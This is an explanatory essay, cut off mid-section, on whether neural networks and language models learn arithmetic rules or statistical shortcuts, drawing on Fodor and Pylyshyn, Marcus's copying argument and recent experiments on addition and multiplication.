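# Do neural networks learn rules or statistical patterns? What arithmetic experiments can and cannot show

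## The question, and why it is asked about sums

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a skill from examples, without anyone writing out the steps. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are large neural networks. Since the 1980s, computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have disagreed about what such a program has learned when it performs well. On the *symbolic account*, it applies rules to variables, whatever their values. On the *statistical account*, it produces answers from regularities in its training data and has no rule that holds beyond them. Much of the recent evidence comes from arithmetic, particularly the addition of whole numbers.

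### One sum, three methods

The philosopher Saul Kripke used the sum 68 + 57 = 125 in a puzzle about rule-following. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the puzzle to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. A system could arrive at 125 by at least three methods.

The system could use a *lookup table*, which stores each problem with its answer. To add 68 and 57, the system finds the entry "68 + 57" and copies the 125 beside it. A table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries, and one that goes up to 999 needs a million. The entry for 68 + 57 doesn't help the system answer 68 + 58.

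It could combine *shortcuts*, partial regularities that narrow the answer without computing it in full. An even number plus an odd number is odd. A number ending in 8 plus a number ending in 7 ends in 5. 68 is close to 70 and 57 is close to 55, so their sum is close to 125. The last two shortcuts together determine the answer. Rounding to the nearest five moves each number by at most 2, so the true sum lies between 121 and 129, and only one number in that range ends in 5. This method works for every pair of numbers below 100, using 100 memorized facts about last digits and 441 memorized sums of multiples of five. Rounding to the nearest ten would be too rough, because the numbers become 70 and 60, and both 125 and 135 remain possible.

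Or it could use column addition, the school method. Start at the right: 8 + 7 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1. Then 6 + 5 plus the carried 1 makes 12, so write 2 and carry 1. No columns remain, so write the 1. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, set the procedure out formally. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ the carry coming into it, with $c_0 = 0$. Then

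$$T_i = a_i + b_i + c_i, \qquad s_i = T_i \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor T_i / 10 \rfloor$$

Here $s_i$ is the digit to write, "mod 10" means the remainder after division by ten, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Each step needs two digits and a carry, and the same instructions work for any number of columns.

An observer who sees only "125" cannot tell which method produced it, but the methods give different results on other problems. The lookup table fails on any pair it lacks, and the shortcuts fail when the numbers are too large for the memorized estimates. Column addition works in principle for numbers of any size, although a person or machine using it may still make mistakes.

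Yuanshan Li, who teaches a course on philosophical issues in AI, discusses this difficulty in a 2025 essay, *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model from 2024, multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but scored only 69.2% on six-digit by eight-digit problems. The lower score does not necessarily show that the model failed to grasp multiplication. A nine-year-old who could multiply four-digit numbers would pass any school exam, and Li suspects that most people would also make mistakes on the longer problems. Teachers therefore ask children to show their working. A language model can also produce working, but Li points out that this is just more output and need not reveal the computation that led to the answer, so the remaining option is to inspect the network itself.

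### What training does

In the standard description, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry, a neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its *weight*. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes on the result. Because all the units do roughly the same thing, the network's abilities depend mainly on its weights.

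Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. The training program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this, often hundreds of thousands of times. If the network then does well on inputs that were not among the examples, it has *generalized*. The kinds and sizes of problem in the examples make up its *training range*, and answering correctly on numbers with more digits than any in that range is *length generalization*.

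A language model's task is to predict the next piece of a text. According to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, such models can have up to trillions of weights and learn from up to trillions of pieces of text. Most are *transformers*, a design in which information at one position in the text can direct the processing to another position. When the training text contains "68 + 57 = 125", adjusting the weights makes 125 a little more probable after "68 + 57 =". Nobody enters the rule for addition. The adjustment depends only on the prediction, so any of the three methods would be sufficient within the training range.

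### Left to right, against the carry

The pieces of text are called *tokens*, and models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Newer versions of Meta's Llama and OpenAI's open GPT models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while Alibaba's Qwen models give each digit its own token. Llama 3 therefore reads "68 + 57 =" as four tokens and answers with one. Qwen reads six tokens and answers with three, produced one at a time, each with a separate run through the network. The token for 125 is just an item in Llama 3's vocabulary, and nothing marks it as ending in 5, so a network that needs this fact has to learn it in training.

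Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, point out that a model with one token per three-digit answer gets no partial credit. If it answers 579 instead of 578, the correction does not indicate which digit was wrong. They trained small transformers on three-digit addition, keeping numbers whole or splitting them into digits, separately for the question and the answer. Their best networks got every sum right with everything split, but averaged 85% with everything whole. They attribute the difference to how the answer is split. Their training curves support this, but the final scores fit less well, since splitting only the question also raised accuracy to 99%. Either way, two models given the same sums may have learned rather different tasks. Of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that the team surveyed, only 11 mentioned how the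 models split numbers, and 83 compared models that split them differently without mentioning it.

A language model writes the leftmost digit of a sum first, but carries travel from the right. Baeumel and her co-authors illustrate the problem in their 2025 paper with 147 + 255. The first digit is 3 or 4, depending on whether a carry arrives from the middle column. The middle digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one from the last column. They do, because 7 + 5 = 12, and the answer is 402. A run of columns through which one carry passes is called a *carry chain*, and in 999 + 1 it covers the whole number. Usually, a model can tell whether a carry is coming by looking one column to the right. If the digits there add up to 10 or more, a carry is coming, and if they add up to 8 or less, it is not. If they add up to 9, the answer depends on columns further to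 the right. A model that looked only one column ahead would therefore be using a fairly good shortcut.

A model can add more accurately if it writes the answer backwards, because each digit then depends only on its own column and a carry already worked out. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that a network of about 10 million weights reached full accuracy on three-digit sums when the answers were reversed, but never when they were written in the usual order. This doesn't show that such networks learn column by column as children do. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers trained to add four numbers mastered the leftmost digit first, whatever order they wrote the digits in.

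The other remedy is to let the model produce *written steps*, often called chain of thought, before its answer. A *single-pass answer* is one given without written steps or tools, even if its digits come out one token at a time. Most of the dispute concerns single-pass answers, because a model that writes out steps can work out the carries in writing. The usual score is *exact match*, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right.

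Language models can clearly do short sums. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Baeumel and a different group of colleagues tested four open models on simple addition without written steps and found accuracies from 98.5% to 100%. It is still unclear how the models do it.

### Rules, symbols, variables and associations

A *variable* is a placeholder that any value of a given kind can fill, like *a* and *b* in "*a* + *b* = *b* + *a*". A *rule* is an operation stated over variables, so it covers cases nobody has tried. A *symbol* is a discrete mark, such as the digit 7 or the word "cat", that a system can copy, compare and rearrange.

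To apply a rule, a system has to track which value fills which role, such as 7 being the first operand. This is called *variable binding*, and it lets one operation work for every value. Subtraction needs it because 7 − 4 and 4 − 7 contain the same symbols but have different answers. Addition needs it too, because 68 and 86 have the same digits in different columns. Variable binding would also explain *systematicity*, which means that a system able to handle one combination can also handle related ones. For example, anyone who can add 68 and 57 can also add 86 and 75.

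A *statistical association* is a tendency of one thing to occur with another in a body of data. For example, "4" usually follows "2 + 2 =" in ordinary text. The strength of an association depends on the data, so if a pair of numbers never appears there, there is no association to measure.

The line between rule and association is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Some shortcuts always work. If two numbers end in 8 and 7, their sum ends in 5, however long they are. Column addition also relies on a lookup table, the hundred single-digit sums that children memorize. It is a rule because the same small table is used in any column, as many times as needed. Every network also follows a rule in a trivial sense. As Li observes, it turns its input into numbers and multiplies them by huge matrices in a fixed way. The interesting question is whether, for sums, this calculation reduces to something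 simple like column addition.

### Three meanings of "symbolic"

A good deal of confusion comes from the word "symbolic", which researchers use in at least three ways.

A system is symbolic in the classical sense, as in "symbolic account", if it applies rules to variables. The model for such a system is the digital computer, which stores information as strings of symbols and transforms them according to a program.

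In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) use "symbolic" to mean something close to the opposite of rule-following. Their "symbolic learners" map a few written digits to one digit of the answer. For example, 27 × 38 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 = 56, and a model can learn to link a final 7 and a final 8 to a final 6 without learning to multiply. They conclude that models do not learn the algorithm, which puts them on the statistical side despite their title.

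The third use concerns what happens inside the network, where all information is stored as *vectors*, or long lists of numbers. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue that these vectors often have a hidden symbolic structure that combines "fillers" with "roles". In the fraction 3/7, for example, 3 fills the role of numerator and 7 the role of denominator. Their evidence includes a language model with about 20 billion weights, far larger than the toy networks to which Li thought such inspection was limited. But the evidence is mostly about how a network stores a problem, and McCoy and colleagues leave for future work how later parts of the network process what is stored.

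A network might therefore hold 68 + 57 as fillers in roles, get the answer by linking digits to digits, and count as symbolic in two senses without applying a general rule. The dispute between the symbolic and statistical accounts is only about whether networks are symbolic in the classical sense.

### Why arithmetic

Li's essay grew out of an exam question about why language models can write eloquent essays yet make mistakes in basic arithmetic. ChatGPT answered that language is full of patterns, whereas arithmetic requires precise rules. Li finds this too generic. The same argument, with "grammar" in place of "arithmetic", was once used to claim that neural networks could never learn a language, yet current models write fluently. Either grammar is not a matter of rules, or networks can learn rules, or both. We can't tell which from the models' fluent English, because linguists disagree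 about which rules, if any, English speakers follow. Even the past tense has irregular forms such as "went" and "built" alongside the regular "-ed".

With addition there is no such argument, because anyone can compute the right answer to any sum, including one that nobody has written down before. Deng and colleagues call arithmetic a "controlled laboratory" because the function that generates the data is known in advance and never changes.

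Test items are also practically unlimited. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so a training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them, and an experimenter who draws a pair at random can be almost certain that the model was not trained on it. The experimenter can choose how many digits the numbers have and how far the carries run, to test cases where a particular shortcut should fail.

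Above all, the rule for addition does not depend on any data. A model might misjudge a film review from a different decade because the language has changed, but that kind of change can't explain a mistake in addition. As Barman and colleagues put it, extra digits change the size of the input but not the rule, so a model that had learned the rule should be able to add numbers longer than those it trained on, apart from the occasional errors that come with longer calculations.

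## The view that rules require symbols

The best-known defence of the symbolic account is Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which is about the human mind. The paper argued against *connectionism*, the then new and popular proposal to explain thinking with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thinking operates on symbols, so a network could explain it only if the network were itself just a symbol system made of unusual parts.

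They thought that knowledge of a language was unlimited in the same way as knowledge of addition, which seems to cover every possible sum even though nobody will ever do more than a finite number of them. People often do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that they lacked memory or attention, not knowledge. A digital computer similarly separates its program from its memory, so its owner can add memory without changing the program, whereas adding units to a network changes the network itself.

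Connectionists could deny that human abilities are unlimited. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, pointed to sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this reply was weak, because people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, in which each clause also contains the next. But they preferred to rest their main argument on systematicity, which does not require human abilities to be unlimited.

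### The argument from systematicity

No English speaker understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might, because they could memorize one entry without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought has no such gaps either. They expected the same even of animals, so that a creature that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

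Words don't always keep the same meaning across contexts. In "kick the bucket", for example, neither "kick" nor "bucket" has its usual meaning. The connectionist Paul Smolensky went further and argued that a network would represent "coffee" differently depending on whether the coffee was in a can, on a tree or in a man. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that some inferences work only if words keep their meaning. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" changed its meaning between the two premises, the conclusion wouldn't follow. They admitted that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are. Arithmetic is a cleaner case, since a 7 in the tens column is worth seventy in every sum.

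They explain systematicity by saying that thoughts have reusable parts. Imagine a machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. This instruction works for any P and Q, including ones the machine has never processed. In a network, by contrast, a unit labelled "A and B" might activate a unit labelled "A". The labels help the human reader, but the first unit has no part that stands for A, so the network could have this connection and still lack one from "C and D" to "C". The arithmetical equivalent is a lookup table, in which a unit for "68 + 57" connects to a unit for "125".

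A connectionist could decide to build only networks without gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this stipulates what needs explaining, and that some mechanism has to ensure that there are no gaps. The demand is fair, but it also applies to their own symbolic account, because a programmer can easily write a symbolic program that adds 68 and 57 but not 86 and 75. Symbols make it easy for a system to be systematic, since a general instruction is shorter than one with exceptions, but they don't guarantee it.

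The premise that drew most fire was that networks have no structured representations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had made numerous attempts to build them. Smolensky's method, the *tensor product*, shows how this can work. Let the list (1, 1, 0) stand for the digit 7 and (0, 1, 1) for the role "first operand". Multiply every number in the first list by every number in the second:

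$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The grid on the right represents "7 is the first operand". No single cell stands for 7, but multiplying the grid by the role's list gives (2, 2, 0), which is twice the code for 7. The network has bound a value to a role without using a symbol in the ordinary sense. By 1994 there were quite a few models of this general kind, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was mostly unclear whether they met the challenge.

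### "Mere implementation"

Fodor and Pylyshyn had a reply ready for any network that succeeded in explaining systematicity. They compared it to the VAX, a computer of the period, which manipulates symbols even though its circuits are simple elements passing activity to one another. Connectionists agreed that a network could be wired to do the same. In that case, Fodor and Pylyshyn said, connectionism describes how a symbol system is built and leaves the theory of thinking unchanged. Connectionists therefore faced a dilemma, since their networks either failed to explain systematicity or merely implemented the theory they were meant to replace.

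That was a serious threat to a psychologist who hoped to replace symbols, but it matters less for the question of what a network has learned about addition. A network that implements column addition has learned the rule, and the symbolic account is true of it. It doesn't need to contain the rule in words. Fodor and Pylyshyn were clear that a symbolic machine can have its whole program wired in. The data, however, must be explicit. The machine needs separable symbols for the digits and their places, and those symbols must cause the answer.

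Recent evidence suggests that some networks meet part of this condition. McCoy and colleagues replaced the process that builds a network's internal vectors with an explicit formula for a symbolic structure, and the network behaved largely the same. When they edited a language model's vectors according to the formula, its behaviour changed as intended. Fodor and Pylyshyn could call this mere implementation. But the networks acquired the structure in training, and in 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of no mechanism except a symbolic architecture that produced pervasive systematicity. If training can produce such an architecture, calling it "mere" implementation understates its significance.

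### The past tense

The first experimental round of the dispute was about English verbs. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to turn a verb into its past tense. It had 460 input units connected directly to 460 output units, and it represented a word, roughly, as a set of three-letter sequences. "Sing" became #si, sin, ing and ng#, with # marking the edge of the word. Without being given a rule, the network added "-ed" to some verbs it had never met and, like a child, made errors such as "breaked" and "taked". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that the past-tense rule might only describe the language, without corresponding to anything in the speaker's head.

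Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a detailed critique in 1988. Children often use irregular verbs correctly before they start saying "breaked", and the network had reproduced this sequence, but only because its trainers had switched abruptly from mostly irregular verbs to mostly regular ones. The three-letter code also failed to distinguish some words. An Australian language has the words *algal*, "straight", and *algalgal*, "ramrod straight", which contain the same three-letter sequences. In later tests by Sandeep Prasada and Pinker, the network gave the past tense of "mail" as "membled". Pinker proposed that people memorize the irregular verbs and apply a rule to the rest, adding "-ed" to the stem whatever it sounds like.

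Connectionists blamed these defects on this network's lack of hidden units, the intermediate layer between input and output, rather than on networks in general, and built better models. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Gary Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2003), reviewed 21 models of inflection. Marcus, a psychologist who wrote his dissertation with Pinker, was hardly neutral, but he made specific comparisons. One 1993 model with hidden units produced blends like "ated" 6.8% of the time and forms like "eated" less than 1% of the time. Preschool children do the opposite, producing forms like "eated" about 4% of the time and blends like "ated" less than 1% of the time. A rule that adds "-ed" to the stem explains the children's errors, because the stem is "eat".

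The same model hardly ever extended "-ed" to unfamiliar-sounding verbs when regular verbs made up less than half of its vocabulary. But German speakers freely add the plural "-s" to new nouns, although fewer than a tenth of German nouns take it. Frequency therefore can't be the only thing that makes a pattern general.

Several models did better, and Marcus found that they contained the rule in some form. In a 1995 model by Mary Hare, Jeffrey Elman and Kim Daugherty, built-in connections copied the verb's stem to a second network, which could then add "-ed". Its designers credited its success partly to the hidden layer, but when Marcus and Justin Halberda removed that layer, the model did just as well. When they removed the second network, the model produced far more blends than people do. Connectionists draw a different conclusion from verbs. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*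 describes a flexible network's ability to learn both regular and irregular patterns as its great strength.

### Copying a binary numeral

Marcus's most exact argument uses an easier task than verbs. A network has to copy four-digit binary numerals. Its training examples, which include 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, are all even numbers, so they end in 0. When the test numeral is 1111, people who have seen the examples answer 1111, but Marcus found that the network generally answered 1110.

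The network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with hidden units between them. The standard training method, *backpropagation*, changes the weight of the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, a_i \, \delta_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of the sending unit, $\delta_j$ is the error signal at the receiving unit, and $\eta$ is a small constant that sets the size of the step.

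Every training numeral ends in 0, so the last input unit's activity is always 0. Training changes each connection leaving that unit by an amount multiplied by this activity, so those connections keep their random starting weights however long training lasts. The last output unit's target is also always 0. Its error signal depends only on its own target and output, so each correction pushes it towards 0, even if the other three output units have learned to copy. The hidden units don't solve this, because although they respond to errors from all four outputs, the weights from them to the last output unit still depend on that unit's errors alone.

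When the network is then given 1111, the last input unit switches on for the first time and sends a signal through connections whose weights did not change during training. The last output unit stays off, as it learned to do in training. Coding "off" as a number other than 0 allows those weights to change, but in Marcus's experience the network still learns only to keep that output constant.

Marcus tested whether the network fails only because one input unit was never used, by adding a fifth input unit that acted as a switch. With the switch off, the network had to invert the numeral, changing each 1 to 0 and each 0 to 1, and it practised on all sixteen numerals. With the switch on, it had to copy the numeral, and it practised only on those ending in 0. It still failed to copy 1111, although it had seen many numerals ending in 1 while learning to invert. It failed because the final output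 digit in training had always been 0 when the input ended in 1, and also when the switch was on, so it had learned to associate both with 0 when the correct digit was 1.

A rule over variables, here $f(x) = x$, has no such difficulty, because applying it only requires substituting 1111 for $x$. A computer chip does this with an identical copying circuit for each digit, and column addition likewise uses one procedure for every column. The network has no such shared procedure. It learns a separate task for each of the four digits, and its training examples for the fourth never include a 1.

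Still, 1110 is a reasonable answer, because "copy all four digits" and "copy three digits and write 0" fit the training examples equally well. Marcus agrees that the network's inference is mathematically sound, but he claims that people don't make it. He also has evidence from infants. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga", then heard entirely new syllables. They looked longer when the new ones broke the pattern. But people don't always generalize so freely, so whether they use a rule has to be settled separately for each skill. When experimenters secretly altered the feedback that adults got while pointing at one or two targets, the adults adjusted mostly near those targets.

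### Which networks the result covers

The copying result applies only to networks that spread a variable over several units and learn by backpropagation or a similar method that adjusts each connection using local information. The inputs must also fall outside the range of the training examples, and the task must require a new output for every new input. People sometimes take the result to show that neural networks cannot learn rules, which is much more than Marcus claimed.

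A network that represents the whole number with a single unit avoids this problem. If the unit's activity is 6 for the number 6 and 15 for the number 15, a connection of weight 1 copies every number and a connection of weight 2 doubles every number. Such a network can learn to copy from very few examples, but the same design leaves it unable to learn anything arbitrary, such as the telephone numbers in a directory. Marcus counts it as a network that implements a rule, along with networks that have *registers*, memory cells that hold any value, and networks whose units signal a binding by firing in rhythm. Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus tested a network on the infant task with and without a register-like memory, and only the version with the memory matched the infants.

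Researchers continued to use the copying problem as a test case. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) cites 2018 work that tried several ways to overcome it.

Transformers came later and do not fit Marcus's description well. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about the digit 1 in one column is available in the others. The equation above therefore gives no reason to expect 1110. It still applies to any input that is never active during training. In some designs, each position in the text has its own learned code, and no training example adjusts the codes for positions beyond the end of the longest one. Experiments are needed to determine how much this reduces accuracy on longer numbers.

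### Multiplication and language models

In October 2023 someone on social media told Marcus that transformers can multiply, and sent him a paper titled *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*. The paper tested MathGLM, a language model with 2 billion weights trained on 50 million arithmetic records. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) praised the tests but drew the opposite conclusion. MathGLM scored 85.16% on five-digit multiplication, and a version a quarter of the size scored 83.45%. Two OpenAI models scored 5.43% and 6.64%. A pocket calculator would score 100% without training. MathGLM also did steadily worse as the numbers grew. Marcus took this to mean that it was "generalizing by similarity", doing well near its training examples without learning an algorithm. He noted that he and Pinker had said nearly the same about verbs in the early 1990s.

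The figures describe the models of 2023. They were good evidence that MathGLM was unreliable, but weaker evidence of why. Longer multiplications are further from the training examples, but they also take more steps, and a system that has learned multiplication can still make mistakes on long problems, as Li argued about o1-mini. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this allowance for people when they attributed human failures on hard cases to limited memory, and Marcus would need to give a reason for not extending it to networks.

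Marcus has generally presented his case as a weighing of evidence. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he wrote that the failures of large models were evidence, not proof, and put the chance that AI will need symbol manipulation "as part of the mix" at 80%. He favours *neurosymbolic* AI, which combines networks with symbolic programs. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue for this approach against the idea that making models larger is enough, maintaining that large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. In a May 2026 post on X, Marcus called AI companies' growing use of conventional software and tools around their models "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for thirty years.

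It may well show that he was right about how to build useful systems, but it has little bearing on what a network learns from arithmetic problems. A chatbot that passes 47,323 × 19,223 to a calculator gets 909,690,029 whether or not the network has any grasp of multiplication, so an experimenter has to test the network without the calculator.

### What to expect from sums

If Marcus is right about networks that have no operations over variables, their accuracy on a sum should depend on how close it is to the training examples. A network trained without any 7s in the hundreds column should do badly when one appears there, even if it has handled 7s in every other column. It should also do badly on numbers longer than any in its training. The number of steps in a sum should not fully explain the errors. An experimenter can test this by comparing sums that need the same number of steps but differ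 in how well the training covered them.

A network would count against his view if it had no built-in copying circuit or registers, learned from a restricted set of sums, and then added correctly well outside that set, with any errors depending only on the length of the calculation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect a network that adds reliably outside its training range to contain separate codes for digits and places, with a common operation working on them, so success alone would not refute them. To refute them, the network would have to succeed without such parts producing its answers. This test is fair only if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as a symbol. Otherwise a defender of the symbolic account can call any successful network an implementation of a symbolic system, and no experiment could count against the account.

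## The view that networks learn statistical shortcuts

The statistical account usually makes a weaker claim than Marcus's copying argument, which was about what certain networks cannot learn. It concerns what networks do learn when several solutions are available. Training favours whichever solution reduces the error soonest, and in arithmetic that tends to be a shortcut. A network can get the last digit of a sum right using only the last digits of the two numbers being added, long before it has a method that works for the whole answer. Once its shortcuts leave few errors, training has little left to correct.

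Someone who holds this view can agree that a transformer with the right weights could carry out column addition, but doubts that ordinary training finds those weights.

### Too many sums to memorize

The simplest version of the view, that networks store the answers, fails for long numbers. There are $10^{2n}$ pairs of $n$-digit numbers, so a lookup table for ten-digit addition would need $10^{20}$ entries. The largest language models have trillions of weights, so each weight would have to hold tens of millions of answers.

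A network that had only memorized its training problems would also fail on shorter problems if they were new to it. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. The training set contained 80,800 of the roughly 81 million such problems, or about one in a thousand. The best network correctly answered all 1,000 test problems, none of which had appeared in training.

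This argument does not rule out shortcuts. Suppose a network stores a table that gives one digit of a sum from the two digits above it and the four digits in the next two columns to the right. The table has a million entries, one for each combination of six digits, and the network can use it in every column. The six digits fail to determine the answer only when the two columns to the right each add up to 9. If the network always outputs the digit that would be correct without a carry in that case, it still gets about 96% of random ten-digit sums completely right. A table that includes only one column to the right has 10,000 entries, and the score drops to about 65%.

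A high score on random ten-digit sums therefore rules out a table of whole problems but not a table of this kind, which is why some experimenters pick sums with long carry chains. The six-digit table is quite close to column addition, differing only in that it cannot pass a carry along arbitrarily many columns.

### A few digits in, one digit out

Deng and colleagues make the most developed case for shortcuts. They further trained two open language models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on multiplication problems in which every digit was a separate token. The models trained on 80% of the 8,100 possible problems with two two-digit numbers, and the final test used another 10%.

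They call a link from a few digits of the question to one digit of the answer a *subgroup*. In 48 × 39 = 1872, the 8 and the 9 determine the final 2. The 4 and the 3 determine the first digit, because a number in the forties times a number in the thirties lies between 1,200 and 1,911. In other problems, the leading digits only narrow down the first digit. The 7 is harder because no two digits of the question determine it. It depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the carry from 8 × 9.

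*Subgroup quality*, written $Q$, measures how far the chosen input digits determine the answer digit. It is 1 when they determine it completely, as they do for the final digit. For each digit $C_j$ of the answer, Deng and colleagues look for the best subgroup that uses $k$ digits of the question, some of them ($A$) from the first number and the rest ($B$) from the second:

$$Q_k(C_j) = \max_{|A|+|B|=k} Q\big(((A,B),\,C_j)\big)$$

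When $k$ is 2, this value is high for the first and last digits of the answer and low for the middle digits. As $k$ increases, the value rises for every digit, but the middle digits are the last to reach a high value.

Accuracy had the same U shape. The models soon got the first and last digits right but struggled with the middle ones. A 2024 version of the paper reported accuracy close to 100% at the ends and below 10% in the middle. Accuracy on the middle digits improved with more training. Deng and colleagues describe this as a climb up a tree, from mappings that use two digits to the full product at the root, which uses them all. They conclude that models learn "a hierarchy of increasingly complex symbol-to-symbol mappings" and never learn the algorithm. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who looked inside language models, reached a similar view and called what they found a "bag of heuristics".

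This conclusion has a problem at the root of the tree, where a model uses every digit that matters. $Q$ doesn't measure how the model combines those digits, so it would be 1 whether the model had stored each problem or multiplied.

The test scores don't settle this either. Without written steps, the models got 73% of the two-digit test problems right, but a lookup table might have done as well. The 8,100 problems include both 48 × 39 and 39 × 48, so if the problems were split randomly between training and test, a table that ignored the order of the two numbers would answer nearly 80% of the test.

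The argument for shortcuts also depends on how simplicity is measured. Deng and colleagues adapted their framework from *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized method of prediction from 1964 that considers every computer program that fits the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. By that standard, long multiplication is simple, because a few lines of code cover numbers of any size, while a table needs a separate entry for each problem. But if simplicity is measured by the number of input digits used, long multiplication is the most complex option, since it uses them all. The argument therefore holds only if training favours solutions that use few digits over solutions that are short to write down. The U shape suggests that it does so early in training, but doesn't show which kind of solution a network ends up with.

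### Would a network learning the real algorithm look different?

The U shape is evidence for shortcuts only if a network learning the real algorithm would learn the digits in a different order. There is good reason to expect the same order, because the middle digits are harder for anyone to compute. When someone multiplies two four-digit numbers by hand, the units digit of the answer needs one product of single digits, the tens digit needs two, the hundreds digit needs three and the thousands digit needs four. Then the count falls again. Every digit except the units digit also needs a carry.

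Bai and colleagues trained the same small network in several ways. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the whole answers. It learned the units, tens and leading digits first, then the hundreds digit, but never learned the four digits between the hundreds and leading digits. Training for more than four times as long didn't help, and neither did using six times as many layers.

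Another version was also trained to predict, at each digit of the answer, that column's total, including the carry. This network reached 99%. It too learned the units, tens and leading digits first, then worked inwards, and learned the sixth digit from the right last. So a network that learned to multiply almost perfectly went through the same U shape as the one that got stuck.

The stuck network still fits the statistical account well. It learned only the easy digits with ordinary training, although the same network could do much better with different training. Where training gets stuck may also depend on how the problem is written. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is hard for transformers because of how the digits are laid out. Each step of the school method involves only two digits and a carry, so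 the task itself doesn't require combining distant digits.

### The test with partial products

Deng and colleagues also asked whether models multiply using *partial products*, the smaller products a person adds up. For 12 × 34, these could be 10 × 30, 10 × 4, 2 × 30 and 2 × 4, as in the lattice method. They tested partial products from four methods, including long multiplication, the Egyptian method of repeated doubling, and repeated addition.

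After training on whole multiplication problems, Llama's accuracy on the partial products rose by about 41 percentage points for the ordinary and lattice methods and 30 points for the Egyptian one. For repeated addition it fell by 59 points. Gemma showed the same pattern with smaller gains. Deng and colleagues doubted that the models were using these products, because a model that used a method would probably use only one, and accuracy had improved for three. When they instead trained models on the partial products and tested them on whole problems, accuracy fell in all eight cases, by 0.2 to 20.3 points. They concluded that the models had learned only digit patterns that partial products share with whole problems.

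The reverse test is weaker evidence than it appears. Someone who practises only partial products, such as 10 × 30 and 2 × 4, doesn't learn to add them up, so there is no strong reason to expect improvement on whole problems. Training a model on one narrow task can also make it worse at others. The ordinary and lattice methods share many single-digit products, so it is not very surprising that they improved together.

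Bai and colleagues looked for partial products inside the network instead. They trained their best network with written steps, removing a few at a time until it had to answer without them. Its first layer combined pairs of digits from the question and stored information about their products. Its second layer then retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer. This shows that a transformer can learn to multiply this way without writing out the steps, but the network was tiny and its training unusual, so the result doesn't show that Llama does the same.

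Deng and colleagues also argue that what an operation means seems to have little effect on how well models learn it. The researchers changed the rules, for example by multiplying every answer by 4, so that 13 × 10 became 520. The models learned the altered multiplication and addition about as well as the normal kind, with differences of less than four points. When the models had to give only the last digit of a sum, however, Gemma's accuracy rose by 26 points and Llama's by 14. Deng and colleagues explain both results by *entropy*, a measure of how many answers are possible and how evenly they are spread. Multiplying by 4 leaves the entropy unchanged, and keeping only the last digit more than halves it. But someone who used column addition would also find the last digit easier, because it needs no carries, and wouldn't find it much harder to add a fixed number at the end.

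### Common numbers and rare numbers

A general method of multiplication should work as well for 23 as for 24. If a model instead relies on examples from its training text, it should do better with numbers that appear there more often.

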